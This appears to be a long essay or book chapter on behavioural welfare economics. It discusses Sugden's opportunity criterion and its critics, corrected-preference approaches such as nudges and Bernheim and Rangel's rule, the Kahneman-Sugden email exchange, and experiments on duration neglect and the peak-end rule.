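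People can be price-sensitive at every moment without having coherent preferences. The woman in Sugden's earlier example, who sold a good for £10 and five minutes later would pay at most £5 to buy it back, preferred a better price both times. Surplus is therefore easier to define than preference satisfaction. But surplus can change with the context, so the analyst has to choose one.

Suppose a beach is free and the government wants to know what access is worth. The analyst could imagine an entry charge, an annual permit, a rise in the price of fuel, or a referendum on paying for the beach through taxes. If visitors had coherent preferences, all these methods would measure the same thing. Since their preferences may not be coherent, Sugden proposes using the *closest market analogue*, the form of payment most like those in a competitive market. For the beach, this means finding out what each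 person would pay for their own access, rather than how much tax they would pay for everybody's.

The answers can differ a lot. An able-bodied person might support paying taxes for wheelchair ramps, because they think society ought to provide them, but give nothing to a charity that builds them. Someone else might oppose a project because their share of the cost seems unfair, even though they would gladly have paid that amount for the benefit they would get.

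Sugden's rule has an awkward consequence for environmental policy. Many people would pay to help mountain gorillas survive even if they never plan to see one. No market could sell the gorillas' survival to one person at a time, so Sugden accepts that the value people place on it may fall outside cost-benefit analysis. Surveys can still measure that value, but an official who looked only at the surplus figure would miss it.

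The analyst also has to decide *when* to value something. Sugden describes a man who plans in the morning to drink moderately, drinks heavily in the evening and regrets it the next day. The bar owner makes money from what the man will pay in the evening, so Sugden would value the drinks at the moment of consumption. Kahneman's total utility includes every hour of the hangover at full weight, while Sugden's surplus includes the hangover only if it affects what the man will pay at the bar.

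### Selling prices, buying prices and getting used to things

Sugden applies the same timing rule to the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. A survey shows how people see a change from their current position, but many of the change's effects will come after they have got used to it.

People judge gains and losses against a *reference point*, the situation they treat as normal. In experiments, the reference point moves quickly. Participants who receive chocolates at the start of a session already treat them as their own when the experimenter offers to buy them a few minutes later. Evidence also suggests that the gap between selling and buying prices tends to shrink as people gain experience trading the good.

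For example, a visitor might make 10 trips a year to a beach when each trip costs £2, and then the cost rises to £4. At first she is attached to her routine and cuts back only to 8 trips, but once she is used to going less often she settles on 4. If her demand changes in a straight line between these points, her annual loss is the £2 rise multiplied by the average number of trips before and after, which is £18 at first and £14 later. Sugden would use the larger figure for the period of adjustment and the smaller one after that. He suspects that the adjustment is usually short, so in most cases the analyst should rely on the long-run figure.

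This implies that surveys of what people would pay understate lasting gains, and surveys of what they would accept as compensation overstate lasting losses. Sugden therefore prefers to study behaviour where possible, such as how often people visit sites that cost different amounts to reach. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis as Market Simulation*, Sugden (2007) favours hedonic pricing over contingent valuation surveys. Hedonic pricing uses differences in house prices to estimate the value of something like quiet.

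Some losses do not fade. When Sugden wrote in 2005, many Californians still regretted the flooding of the Hetch Hetchy valley, which was approved in 1913. He says that lasting pain of this kind should count in full. But an official has to predict which losses will fade, and may have to overrule what people say the loss is worth to them. This gives officials a lot of discretion for a theory based on people's own choices. Sugden compares the analyst to an entrepreneur who predicts what customers will pay, but officials, unlike entrepreneurs, usually don't lose money when they guess wrong.

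### Advice to citizens

Welfare economists often write as if they were advising a benevolent planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden instead addresses citizens looking for arrangements that benefit each of them. This makes him a *contractarian*, someone who justifies arrangements by showing that each person has reason to agree to them. Dold and Lewis (2023), in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, quote his requirement that each individual recognise the criterion for judging arrangements as "a representation of his interests, as he perceives them".

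Sugden expects people to accept the opportunity criterion because they don't know what they will want in future, and more options will help them get whatever that turns out to be. He supports this with an ideal of the *responsible agent*, who regards her past, present and future actions as her own even when they conflict. She therefore counts an option as hers even if only her future self will want it.

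Sugden (2023), in *Voluntariness and the bounds of cost–benefit analysis*, draws a rule from the book's account of markets as networks of mutually beneficial transactions. An analyst should leave out effects that people pass on to one another through voluntary dealings. Suppose a £10 million subsidy pays for faster trains. Passengers gain £8 million of surplus, and drivers gain £6 million from less crowded roads. A conventional analyst would count benefits of £14 million and approve the subsidy. Sugden would count the £10 million, because taxpayers have no choice about paying it, and the £6 million, because drivers get it without buying anything. He would leave out the passengers' £8 million, so the subsidy would fail the cost–benefit test.

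Sugden argues that the train company should find ways to make passengers pay for benefits they value. Governments do not normally compensate other firms for charging customers less than they would have paid, and applying the same rule to the train company treats firms equally. But Sugden admits that no company can charge every passenger the most they would pay, so a service can be worth more than it costs and still lose money.

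Fumagalli doubts that an economist can ever show that a real policy is in the separate interest of every person it affects, as Sugden requires. Unless Sugden relaxes this requirement, he cannot support a policy that most people prefer and that does the rest no serious harm, though a defender of preference satisfaction can. Fumagalli also objects that Sugden starts from what people currently own. If past injustice produced those holdings, people who start with little may see no reason to accept a standard that leaves the holdings as they are.

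Sugden acknowledges that the opportunity criterion does not settle how an economy should distribute its resources. In his 2023 article, he describes a default presumption that governments should handle redistribution separately from project appraisal. A poor citizen could reasonably accept this if the redistribution happens. If it doesn't, Fumagalli's objection is serious, because Sugden himself requires that each person be able to endorse the standard.

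### Reforms that open some options and close others

One opportunity set is clearly larger than another if it contains all the same options and at least one more. Most reforms do not simply add options in this way. Fumagalli points out that Sugden does not try to compare sets when neither contains the other, and argues that this leaves policymakers without the comparisons they need.

One test case is Sugden's discussion of American fuel-economy rules, which require manufacturers to sell a larger share of efficient cars. To find buyers, manufacturers have to make efficient cars cheaper and inefficient ones more expensive. Suppose the monthly cost of an inefficient car rises from £200 to £210, while that of an efficient car falls from £250 to £235. Drivers can no longer get an inefficient car for £200, but they can now get an efficient one for £235, so neither the old set of options nor the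 new one contains the other.

Sugden handles this case by measuring surplus. People who would buy the inefficient car anyway lose £10 a month, and people who would buy the efficient car anyway gain £15. The analyst adds these amounts to the gain or loss for people who switch, the change in manufacturers' profits and the value of lower emissions.

Sugden would not count the money that drivers save on fuel, because he treats it as part of how people adjust to the new car prices. This omission is large, since fuel savings made up 84% of the total benefits in an analysis by the US Department of Transportation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends counting them because he thinks buyers neglect fuel costs through short-sightedness, inattention and similar errors. One study he cites found that buyers would pay only 15 to 38 cents more for a car whose official rating implied a dollar of fuel savings.

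Sugden replies that efficient and inefficient cars may differ in other ways that buyers care about. If a government banned expensive cheese, people would spend less on cheese, but that would not show they were better off. He also notes that the official ratings had turned out to be wrong and the study relied on a correction to them, so buyers may have had good reason to distrust the ratings. These points weaken the evidence that buyers are making a mistake, though they don't show that buyers aren't.

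Officials can measure surplus, but the result depends on what people would pay, which varies with their income and the context. The opportunity criterion was attractive partly because it didn't require such information. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, Sugden accepts that nobody can measure opportunity directly and suggests using real income where markets are competitive. Fumagalli objects that markets often aren't competitive. The objection is a good one because analysts need these measurements most where markets work badly.

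### People who want to bind themselves

Schubert's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) challenges Sugden's ideal of the responsible agent. People who are unsure what they will want in future sometimes choose to restrict their options. Schubert argues that Sugden's standard assumes they will reject any such constraint, and that the responsible agent is therefore not a convincing role model.

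Sugden answers that the responsible agent need not approve of every desire she may later have. She leaves future decisions to her future self, who may think carefully before acting on those desires. Meanwhile, she can try to develop better tastes. For policy, he thinks the relevant question is whether a government should enforce a restriction on someone because they wanted it earlier.

Markets do not reliably provide such restrictions. In the 2005 paper, Sugden gives the example of someone who signs a contract to save for ten years. In the second year she wants an expensive holiday, so she borrows the money from another bank. The contract can bind her only if something stops the second bank from lending, which means preventing a transaction that she and the bank both want.

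Schubert also suggests that constraints can protect people from having too many options. He cites an experiment in which shoppers who could sample 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could sample six. Sugden responds that later research has not replicated the result, and that Walmart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges. He is also unconvinced by Schubert's alternative standard, the opportunity to learn new preferences, because most people doing their weekly shopping would rather have a well-stocked supermarket than a niche shop full of things they have never tried.

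But Sugden concedes that some people would choose to have others enforce a constraint on them, for example to help them resist impulses to consume addictive products. He says a contractarian has to take account of this, and that the criterion may need amending for such cases. He calls these cases exceptional, whereas Fumagalli says people frequently constrain themselves.

The concession matters even if these cases are rare. Suppose a gambler asks every betting shop in town to refuse his bets for a year. A contractarian has a strong reason to support a law that makes the shops comply, because the gambler asked to be refused and other gamblers remain free to bet. But the law closes options he may want next month, which counts against it under the opportunity criterion. By allowing that the criterion may need to change, Sugden gives priority to what people would agree to.

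### Having options and feeling in control

Dold and Lewis agree with much of Sugden's criticism of welfare economics but think options alone are not enough. Following the economist Amartya Sen, they distinguish the options a person has from the person's control over how they choose. Too many options can overwhelm someone, and adding an item to a menu can make another item look better. People who realise how much such things have influenced them may not feel that their choices are their own. Dold and Lewis therefore want economists to consider people's ability to reflect on their preferences, imagine what they could do with their options and judge whether those plans fit their goals. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a similar case using self-determination theory, a psychological account of what people need to feel in charge of their lives.

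Dold and Lewis report Sugden's objection that Sen's broader idea of freedom conflicts with a contractarian approach. It risks letting an economist decide which choices are reflective enough to respect. Dold and Lewis reply that people who know their preferences depend on context may themselves want protection for both their options and their control over choosing. They also accept a limit that Sugden should welcome, which is that an economist may not claim that fewer options would give people more control unless the people concerned see it that way.

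Sugden could accept much of what Dold and Lewis want without giving anything up. Teaching people about personal finance and making prices clear both leave all their options open. Clear prices also help to make his market result true, because competition protects an inconsistent customer only if she can see who is offering the better deal. Their views conflict when a government removes options to make choosing easier, because some people may want the longer list. A shop or a pension provider can often offer a short list to customers who ask for one and keep the full list for everyone else.

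## The compromise of corrected preferences

Sugden would leave people's conflicting wants as they are, but many behavioural economists, who bring psychology into economics, would rather correct them. They doubt that every purchase shows what makes the buyer better off, but they also don't want officials to impose their own idea of a good life. Their compromise is to satisfy *corrected preferences*, the preferences a person would supposedly have without errors of reasoning, information or self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the search for them "preference purification".

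Some corrections are hard to object to. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the general method but accept that it is reasonable to call these choices mistakes. People presumably want to pay less for the same electricity, and anyone with a calculator can check which tariff costs less.

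### Something has to go at the front of the counter

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler imagine a harder case, a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director knows that some items are healthier than others, and she has to put something at the front. She can't just give customers what they would choose, because their choices depend on where she puts the food.

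In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) conclude that some paternalism is unavoidable in such cases. They want planners to steer people towards choices that improve their welfare without taking away their freedom to choose. Putting the fruit at the front would be a *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that influences choices but leaves every option open.

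In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Since people sometimes choose badly, the test is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Suppose a customer called Joe takes cake when it is at the front, but would take fruit if he had all these advantages. His corrected preference is for fruit, and the director helps him by moving the fruit forward.

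Infante and colleagues point out that this works only if Joe's corrected preference does not itself depend on the display. If a perfectly attentive and self-controlled Joe also took whatever was at the front, the director could not use his corrected preference to choose a display. They complain that Thaler and Sunstein rely on this assumption without defending it.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

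In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid guessing what an improved Joe would want by working directly from people's choices. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the value of the options. Examples are which option is labelled the status quo and when the person decides. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, in any context that counts.

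Let X be a set of options, let d be the ancillary conditions, and let C(X, d) be the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under d. The analyst decides which pairs (X, d) count. Then x is better than y, written x P\* y, if C(X, d) excludes y for every pair that counts in which X contains both x and y.

The rule cannot rank options in a circle, even for people whose choices are circular. Suppose it ranked cake above fruit, fruit above yoghurt and yoghurt above cake. Someone facing all three could then never choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite set of options appears in some context that counts, and that the person always chooses something from it, so the circle is impossible.

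The rule also never ranks an alternative above the option a person chose over it, as long as they made the choice in a context that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked than theirs does.

Even so, theirs can leave the important pair unranked. Suppose the cafeteria sells cake, fruit and liquorice, and a customer chooses as follows.

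| Food at the front | Customer's choice |
|---|---|
| Cake | Cake |
| Fruit | Fruit |
| Liquorice | Cake |

The customer never takes liquorice, so cake and fruit are both better for them than liquorice, and a director with room for only two foods should drop it. But when cake and fruit are both available, the customer sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. The rule therefore does not rank cake against fruit, which is the comparison the director needed to decide what to put at the front.

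She could get a ranking by deciding that some contexts don't count. Fruit would rank above cake if she kept only the layout with fruit at the front, and below it if she kept only the other two. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude contexts, such as those that confuse or manipulate people, but want them to state their reasons openly. All the correcting happens at this stage, so the analyst's reasons for excluding a context matter more than the rule.

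Sugden's drinker, who abandons his morning plan in the evening, raises the same difficulty. One analyst might exclude the evening choice as a lapse of self-control, while another might exclude the morning choice, arguing that people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel consider both arguments for choices of this kind and conclude that the choices alone cannot settle the matter. They prefer to count both choices and accept the ambiguity.

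The rule does better with amounts of money. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students who could choose between the mug and cash, and $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it, although both groups would go home with either a mug or money. If one person gave both answers, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8 for her, because both answers agree on those amounts. It would give no ranking between $3.12 and $7.12.

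"Never" is also a demanding standard, because people's choices vary at random as well as with context. An analyst who took every recorded choice at face value would lose a ranking each time somebody's attention slipped, so in practice analysts have to exclude some of these slips, as they do choices made in confusing contexts.

### An agent inside a shell

Although Infante and colleagues regard Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to the others, they mainly criticise economists who look for a complete set of corrected preferences. They argue that this search assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell. In this picture, inattention keeps information from the agent, limited ability spoils its calculations, and weak self-control stops it from carrying out its decisions. Psychology explains the faults in the shell, but nobody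 explains how the agent came to be rational.

Infante and colleagues doubt that it helps to identify the agent with System 2, as readers of Kahneman might. System 2 is his term for slow, reflective thinking, in contrast to the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. It evolved later than System 1, and Kahneman described it as something System 1 calls on when in difficulty. System 2 may be good at checking a sum without having its own preference between cake and fruit.

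Infante and colleagues test the idea with an imaginary character called SuperReasoner. He has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that these facts and everything he cares about still don't determine which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it, so his choices could depend on the display even though he makes no errors.

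If a rational person must have a settled preference between any two foods, SuperReasoner could meet that requirement by picking one arbitrarily and sticking to it. But the director cannot find out which one he would pick, and an arbitrary choice by an imaginary person would tell her very little about Joe.

More technical methods have similar problems. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker propose a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers. This is Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people weigh probabilities unevenly and feel losses more strongly than gains. She then removes the uneven weights and the extra dislike of losses, and uses the utilities that remain to calculate which treatment has the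 highest expected utility.

To see whether this removes an error, Infante and colleagues apply it to the Allais paradox, which consists of two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second. Expected utility theory multiplies the utility u of each prize by its probability. If u is zero for winning nothing, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies the opposite. Prospect theory allows both choices, because the step from 99% to certainty feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%.

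The doctor's method treats that feeling as a mistake about probability. But the people making these choices know the probabilities, because the experimenter has told them. They choose *as if* they held false beliefs, but this doesn't show that they reasoned from false beliefs.

Infante and colleagues do not object to a doctor adjusting a patient's answers to fit the consistent model she needs to reach a decision. They call this *regularisation*. An economist modelling unemployment might likewise assign every worker one home address, although some have two and some have none. This simplification may be useful, but it does not uncover a fact about the workers that they had failed to notice.

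This critique shows that removing someone's errors can leave them without a preference. It doesn't show how often that happens, and Kahneman and Sugden disagreed about how often it does.

### Kahneman on hidden rationality, 1979 to 1996

Kahneman's statements on the subject had changed over the years. His and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory presented a mass of evidence against expected utility theory. In a short passage that Sugden quotes, they called the resulting inconsistencies "normatively unacceptable". They wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them, but often have no opportunity to discover that they are breaking rules they wish to obey.

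Sugden finds this concession puzzling because it assumes that people have consistent preferences underneath their inconsistent choices, and the paper offers no evidence of such preferences. He first guessed that a referee had insisted on it. Later he wondered whether Kahneman and Tversky had decided to fight on only one front. Tversky's views may also have contributed. In an interview quoted by Starmer and Sugden, Kahneman recalled that Tversky had "enormous respect for utility theory, much more than me".

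Some of their own evidence was soon hard to reconcile with the passage. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, held that a rational preference should not reverse when only the description of the options changes. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report an experiment with one such change, in which they asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes.

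| Version | Safe programme | Risky programme | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that none are | Safe, 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | Risky, 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes. People who answered both and saw that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to play safe with lives saved, to gamble with lives lost and to give consistent answers. They had every opportunity to correct the anomaly but could not. Kahneman and Tversky compared such effects to visual illusions, which persist even after people know about them.

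In 1996 Kahneman criticised the economist Charles Plott for an argument close to the 1979 passage. Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis* was that each person has coherent preferences and learns to act on them with enough practice and incentive. Psychology would be needed only to explain departures from such behaviour. Kahneman called this division "deeply problematic" and compared it to a science of vision that explained illusions but took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance. The same cue helps them judge distance correctly on a clear day, so a psychologist who studied only the errors would miss how sight works.

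### The emails of February 2015

Sugden liked Kahneman's comment on Plott and thought his own critique with Infante and Lecouteux was in the same spirit, so he was surprised when he sent Kahneman the paper and Kahneman disagreed with it. Kahneman said that he shared Thaler and Sunstein's position and that the paper misrepresented it.

In Kahneman's account, people's choices depend on context, but people also have preferences about the context in which they choose. They often feel that some of their choices are closer to their "true self" than others. Most people, he wrote, would say they express their true self better when they are calm, have time to reflect and look at a question broadly. Someone who saves nothing may feel that their true self wants to save, whether or not saving would make their days more pleasant. Kahneman was describing which of their choices people endorse, which is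 separate from the measured experience he had defended elsewhere.

Kahneman's best example was the lost ticket. A theatregoer discovers on arrival that they have lost either their ticket or its price in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket now. The loss is the same size either way, but people are more reluctant to buy when they have lost the ticket. Kahneman described an informal study in which people answered both questions, one right after the other. Those asked about the lost ticket first often refused to buy, then said they would buy when asked about the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. He inferred that people regard the broader question, about money, as a better guide to what they really want.

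People who were asked about the money first carried their answer over to the ticket, but those asked about the ticket first did not carry theirs over to the money. This asymmetry supports Kahneman, though a sceptic could call it another context effect, since people's answers about the ticket depended on what they had just heard. Kahneman gave no figures, and a proper test would also ask people which answer they stood by.

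He did not think that appealing to the true self always gave an answer. People who saw that their choices about lives saved and lives lost conflicted were "dumbfounded", a term he took from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and neither version of the problem seemed to them to reveal what they truly preferred. "Preference is gone," he wrote, because the emotions behind the choices attach to saving and losing lives rather than to the final outcomes, which are identical. He was comfortable that his approach offered no solution in such cases, and denied that this meant "anything goes" in other cases.

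Sugden replied that appealing to a true self, in the cases where it worked, was still an appeal to hidden rationality. If Joe's true self endorses fruit wherever it is on the counter, that self has the kind of context-independent preference that the critique was about. Sugden also doubted that people think in terms of true selves as much as Kahneman supposed, or that they always identify with their calmer moments. Their view of who they really are might depend on context too.

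Kahneman answered that the individual, not the planner, selects the best context for choosing. But the cafeteria director doesn't consult customers before she arranges the counter. Sugden pointed out that she has to act on her beliefs about which context each customer would select, which assumes that customers have stable and predictable views about this. Kahneman then wrote that he might now see the issue. He had thought that Sugden was using "latent preferences" to mean fully rational ones. The preferences Thaler and Sunstein had in mind, he said, were "only less unreasonable than some alternatives". Sugden agreed that they had converged on where they agreed and disagreed.

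This account of what they agreed on comes from Sugden, who abbreviated the emails and published them after Kahneman's death, so Kahneman had no chance to comment. Sugden read Kahneman as withdrawing the 1979 passage, because Kahneman no longer claimed that people have hidden preferences that obey expected utility theory. Both men accepted that true preferences, if they exist, may be incomplete. Sugden still thought that Kahneman's idea required context independence in two ways, because the true self must give one answer to the choice and must also identify the same context as best whenever asked. He was more doubtful than Kahneman that this happens often enough to guide policy. He recognised that this disagreement was largely about facts, but he also found the idea of a true self "ultimately problematic".

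Researchers could investigate the factual part by asking people on different days, and in different moods, which of their choices they endorse. Asking them after a nudge is less informative. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) discusses a proposal that cafeterias use smaller plates, because large ones supposedly create an illusion that makes people take too much. Supporters of the proposal say that customers are just as satisfied afterwards. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so small plates may introduce a bias instead of removing one. Customers could be satisfied in either case, so their satisfaction doesn't show which has happened.

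Fabian and Dold prefer to look at how people form lasting preferences. In their example, a would-be astronaut takes a course in astrochemistry and joins a gymnastics club. She loves the course but keeps skipping the gym. If skipping it doesn't upset her, a research job on the ground may suit her better. Preferences formed through such trial and feedback should be fairly stable, and an official might reasonably promote them. This gives the idea of a true self some psychological content. However, the theory applies best to careers and ways of life, and they admit that it offers little insight into why people choose one brand of butter over another.

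### Corrected preferences without an inner agent

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts most of the critique but tries to save Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Thoma first poses a dilemma for anyone who says that people have complete corrected preferences. If these preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own judgement, which is hard to believe of people who make the Allais choices. If they are only what people would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, a person who already knew everything might not want to read, but that would not justify closing a library to people who know less.

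Thoma's solution is to start from people's desires about the features of their options. Joe may want his lunch to be healthy, tasty and cheap without having ranked every item on the counter. When he has to choose, he forms a preference by weighing these desires against each other. He makes a mistake if he misunderstands what is on offer. For instance, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might reject a mince pie because she doesn't know that it is sweet and contains no meat. The director can disregard such a choice, though Thoma wants strong evidence first.

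If there is no such mistake, a customer who switches between chocolate and a banana may have desires that don't determine which to choose. The display leads them to pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and both choices are acceptable ways of weighing the same desires. Someone who never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, gives much better evidence that other foods serve their desires more fully. This explanation doesn't require an inner agent, and when the rule gives no ranking, that may accurately reflect the customer's situation.

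This is a good defence of the rule, but how much we can learn from a consistent choice depends on the range of contexts in the data. A customer who has only seen fruit at the back of the counter may choose cake every time, and the rule would then rank cake above fruit. Thoma also leaves open the objection that the rule still lets an official override people's mistaken ideas about how to get what they want. Someone who respects people's judgement about their goals, even when it is wrong, might also want to respect their judgement about the means.

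Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes the bolder claim that satisfying a person's *informed preferences* is what makes them better off. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. Fumagalli considers it untenable to use the *ideal* preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited ability as the standard. Informed preferences are less demanding, because they can rest on incomplete information and the person who holds them can also have some inconsistent preferences. Fumagalli replies to Infante and colleagues that the conditions for being informed apply to the preferences themselves, not to the process that produced them, so an economist can check whether a preference meets them without supposing that an inner agent formed it.

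Fumagalli also thinks the practical difficulties are smaller than critics suggest. An analyst can usually learn something from the consistent part of people's choices. Researchers can ask factual questions to check whether people understood their options, or use eye tracking to check whether they looked at those options. In experiments, people have also been willing to revise intransitive choices once they saw the problem.

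That last finding doesn't extend to every anomaly. The people who saw their conflicting answers about the disease wanted to keep both. Where values vary with the frame, Fumagalli suggests that analysts can still set upper and lower bounds on what people would pay. For example, the thousand people would together pay £5,000 to keep a small park but would want £10,000 to give it up. If both answers count, the park is worth saving at a cost of £4,000 and not at £12,000. Its actual cost of £7,000 falls between the bounds, so the official learns that the evidence about people's preferences cannot justify either decision. She would not have learned this from a survey that asked only one of the questions.

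### One lunch, three standards

Suppose cake and fruit cost the same, and Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter. Researchers record how he feels on cake days and on fruit days. With cake, he spends a quarter of an hour at +6 and then two sluggish hours at +1, for a total utility of 3.5. With fruit, he spends a quarter of an hour at +4 and then two hours at +2, for a total of 5. The table compares two changes to a counter that now has cake at the front.

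| Standard | Move fruit to the front | Stop selling cake |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced utility | Better, by 1.5 | Better, by 1.5 |
| Opportunity | No difference, as Joe can still get both | Worse, as Joe loses an option |
| Corrected preferences, by Bernheim and Rangel's rule with both layouts counting | No ranking | No ranking |
| Corrected preferences, by Joe's true self | Better if he endorses fruit, no answer if he is dumbfounded | The same, though libertarian paternalists would keep the cake on sale |

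Neither the opportunity criterion nor Bernheim and Rangel's rule favours moving fruit to the front. Under the opportunity criterion the two layouts are equally good, because Joe is free to buy the same things in both, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves open the possibility that one lunch is much better for him than the other.

The experience standard favours both changes equally only if Joe feels the same about fruit he chose and fruit he had to settle for. If he resented the missing cake enough to lose a point in each of the next two hours, his total would fall from 5 to 3. Moving the fruit forward would still be an improvement, but taking the cake away would leave him worse off than before.

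## Whether people choose what will feel best

Joe takes cake whenever it is at the front, although it leaves him sluggish for two hours and fruit would give him a better afternoon. Kahneman's case for measuring experience is strongest if choices like this are common and mistaken. An official who knows that Joe has misjudged how the cake will make him feel can claim to be helping him get what he wanted. The official cannot claim this if Joe foresaw the sluggishness and took the cake anyway.

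Joe can judge how a lunch will feel by remembering earlier lunches or imagining the next one. Kahneman looked for errors in both memory and imagination. *Remembered utility* is a person's later overall judgement of how good or bad an episode was, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that it is the only kind of utility people can learn to maximise through experience. If memory is systematically wrong, practice may not help, because each repetition leaves the same misleading memory.

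### The worst moment and the last

According to the *peak-end rule*, people remember how good or bad an episode felt as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final moment. Its length makes little difference, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. Suppose a patient has two dental treatments and rates the pain once a minute.

| Treatment | Pain in each minute | Total pain | Average of peak and end |
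|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 8, 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Longer | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 6 |

The longer treatment contains all the pain of the shorter one plus another minute of pain, but the patient remembers the longer one as milder and would rather repeat it. This conflicts with the two conditions of Kahneman's theory that are hardest to dispute, which together imply that an extra minute of pain can never improve an episode.

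Varey and Kahneman found this pattern in how people judge a stranger's discomfort. Participants read ratings that someone had supposedly made every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4.

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people 16 short films without plots. Half the films were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes, and each person saw a mix of long and short versions. Participants moved a slider to show how they felt as they watched, and rated each film overall when it ended.

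The average of peak and end predicted these overall ratings well, with a correlation of 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. After the researchers allowed for peak and end, a film's length had almost no correlation with its rating (0.06 and −0.02). Because people might have taken "overall" to mean "at its worst", the researchers ran a second experiment, in which they asked 96 people to help choose clips for future viewers. Participants ranked the films by how much each would add to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a whole videotape. Length should have mattered to these rankings, but it had no effect.

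Donald Redelmeier, a doctor, and Kahneman found the same neglect of duration among patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their pain every minute and later rated their total pain. The examinations lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, with an average of 23. The patients' ratings of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their peak pain and their pain at the end, but only 0.03 with the length of the examination.

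The doctors also made the error of neglecting how long the examination lasted. When the researchers asked them whether each patient should have had more anaesthetic, the correlation between their answers and the length of the examination was 0.05. An official who consulted the staff to avoid relying on patients' faulty memories would therefore have gained nothing.

Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge an episode by a representative moment, which they form by combining several moments. People leave out the episode's duration, even when they know how long it lasted. The researchers compare this with an old finding that rats' fear of an electric shock depends on the shock's strength and not its duration. Such a memory may be good enough for deciding what to avoid, and natural selection favours survival and reproduction, which doesn't necessarily require minimising pain.

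### Half a minute more of cold water

Someone could misremember an episode and still choose well, for example by looking at a clock, so Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested choices directly in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a separate trial, each student held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Half the students had the shorter trial first.

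The experimenter then asked the 32 students which trial they wanted to repeat, and 22 chose the longer one. Anyone trying to minimise their pain would have chosen the shorter one. In a second version of the experiment, without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

The choices depended on whether the ending felt better. For 21 of the students, discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the last half minute, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only 5 of them chose it. The 21 students' discomfort averaged 8.5 after a minute and 4.4 at the end. If it had stayed at 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fallen steadily, the longer trial would have involved about 38% more discomfort in total than the shorter one.

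Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. Most of the students wrongly said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall. Nobody mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and one student, after comparing the lengths of the two trials, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The researchers also doubt that anyone would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds to stay in the slowly warming water.

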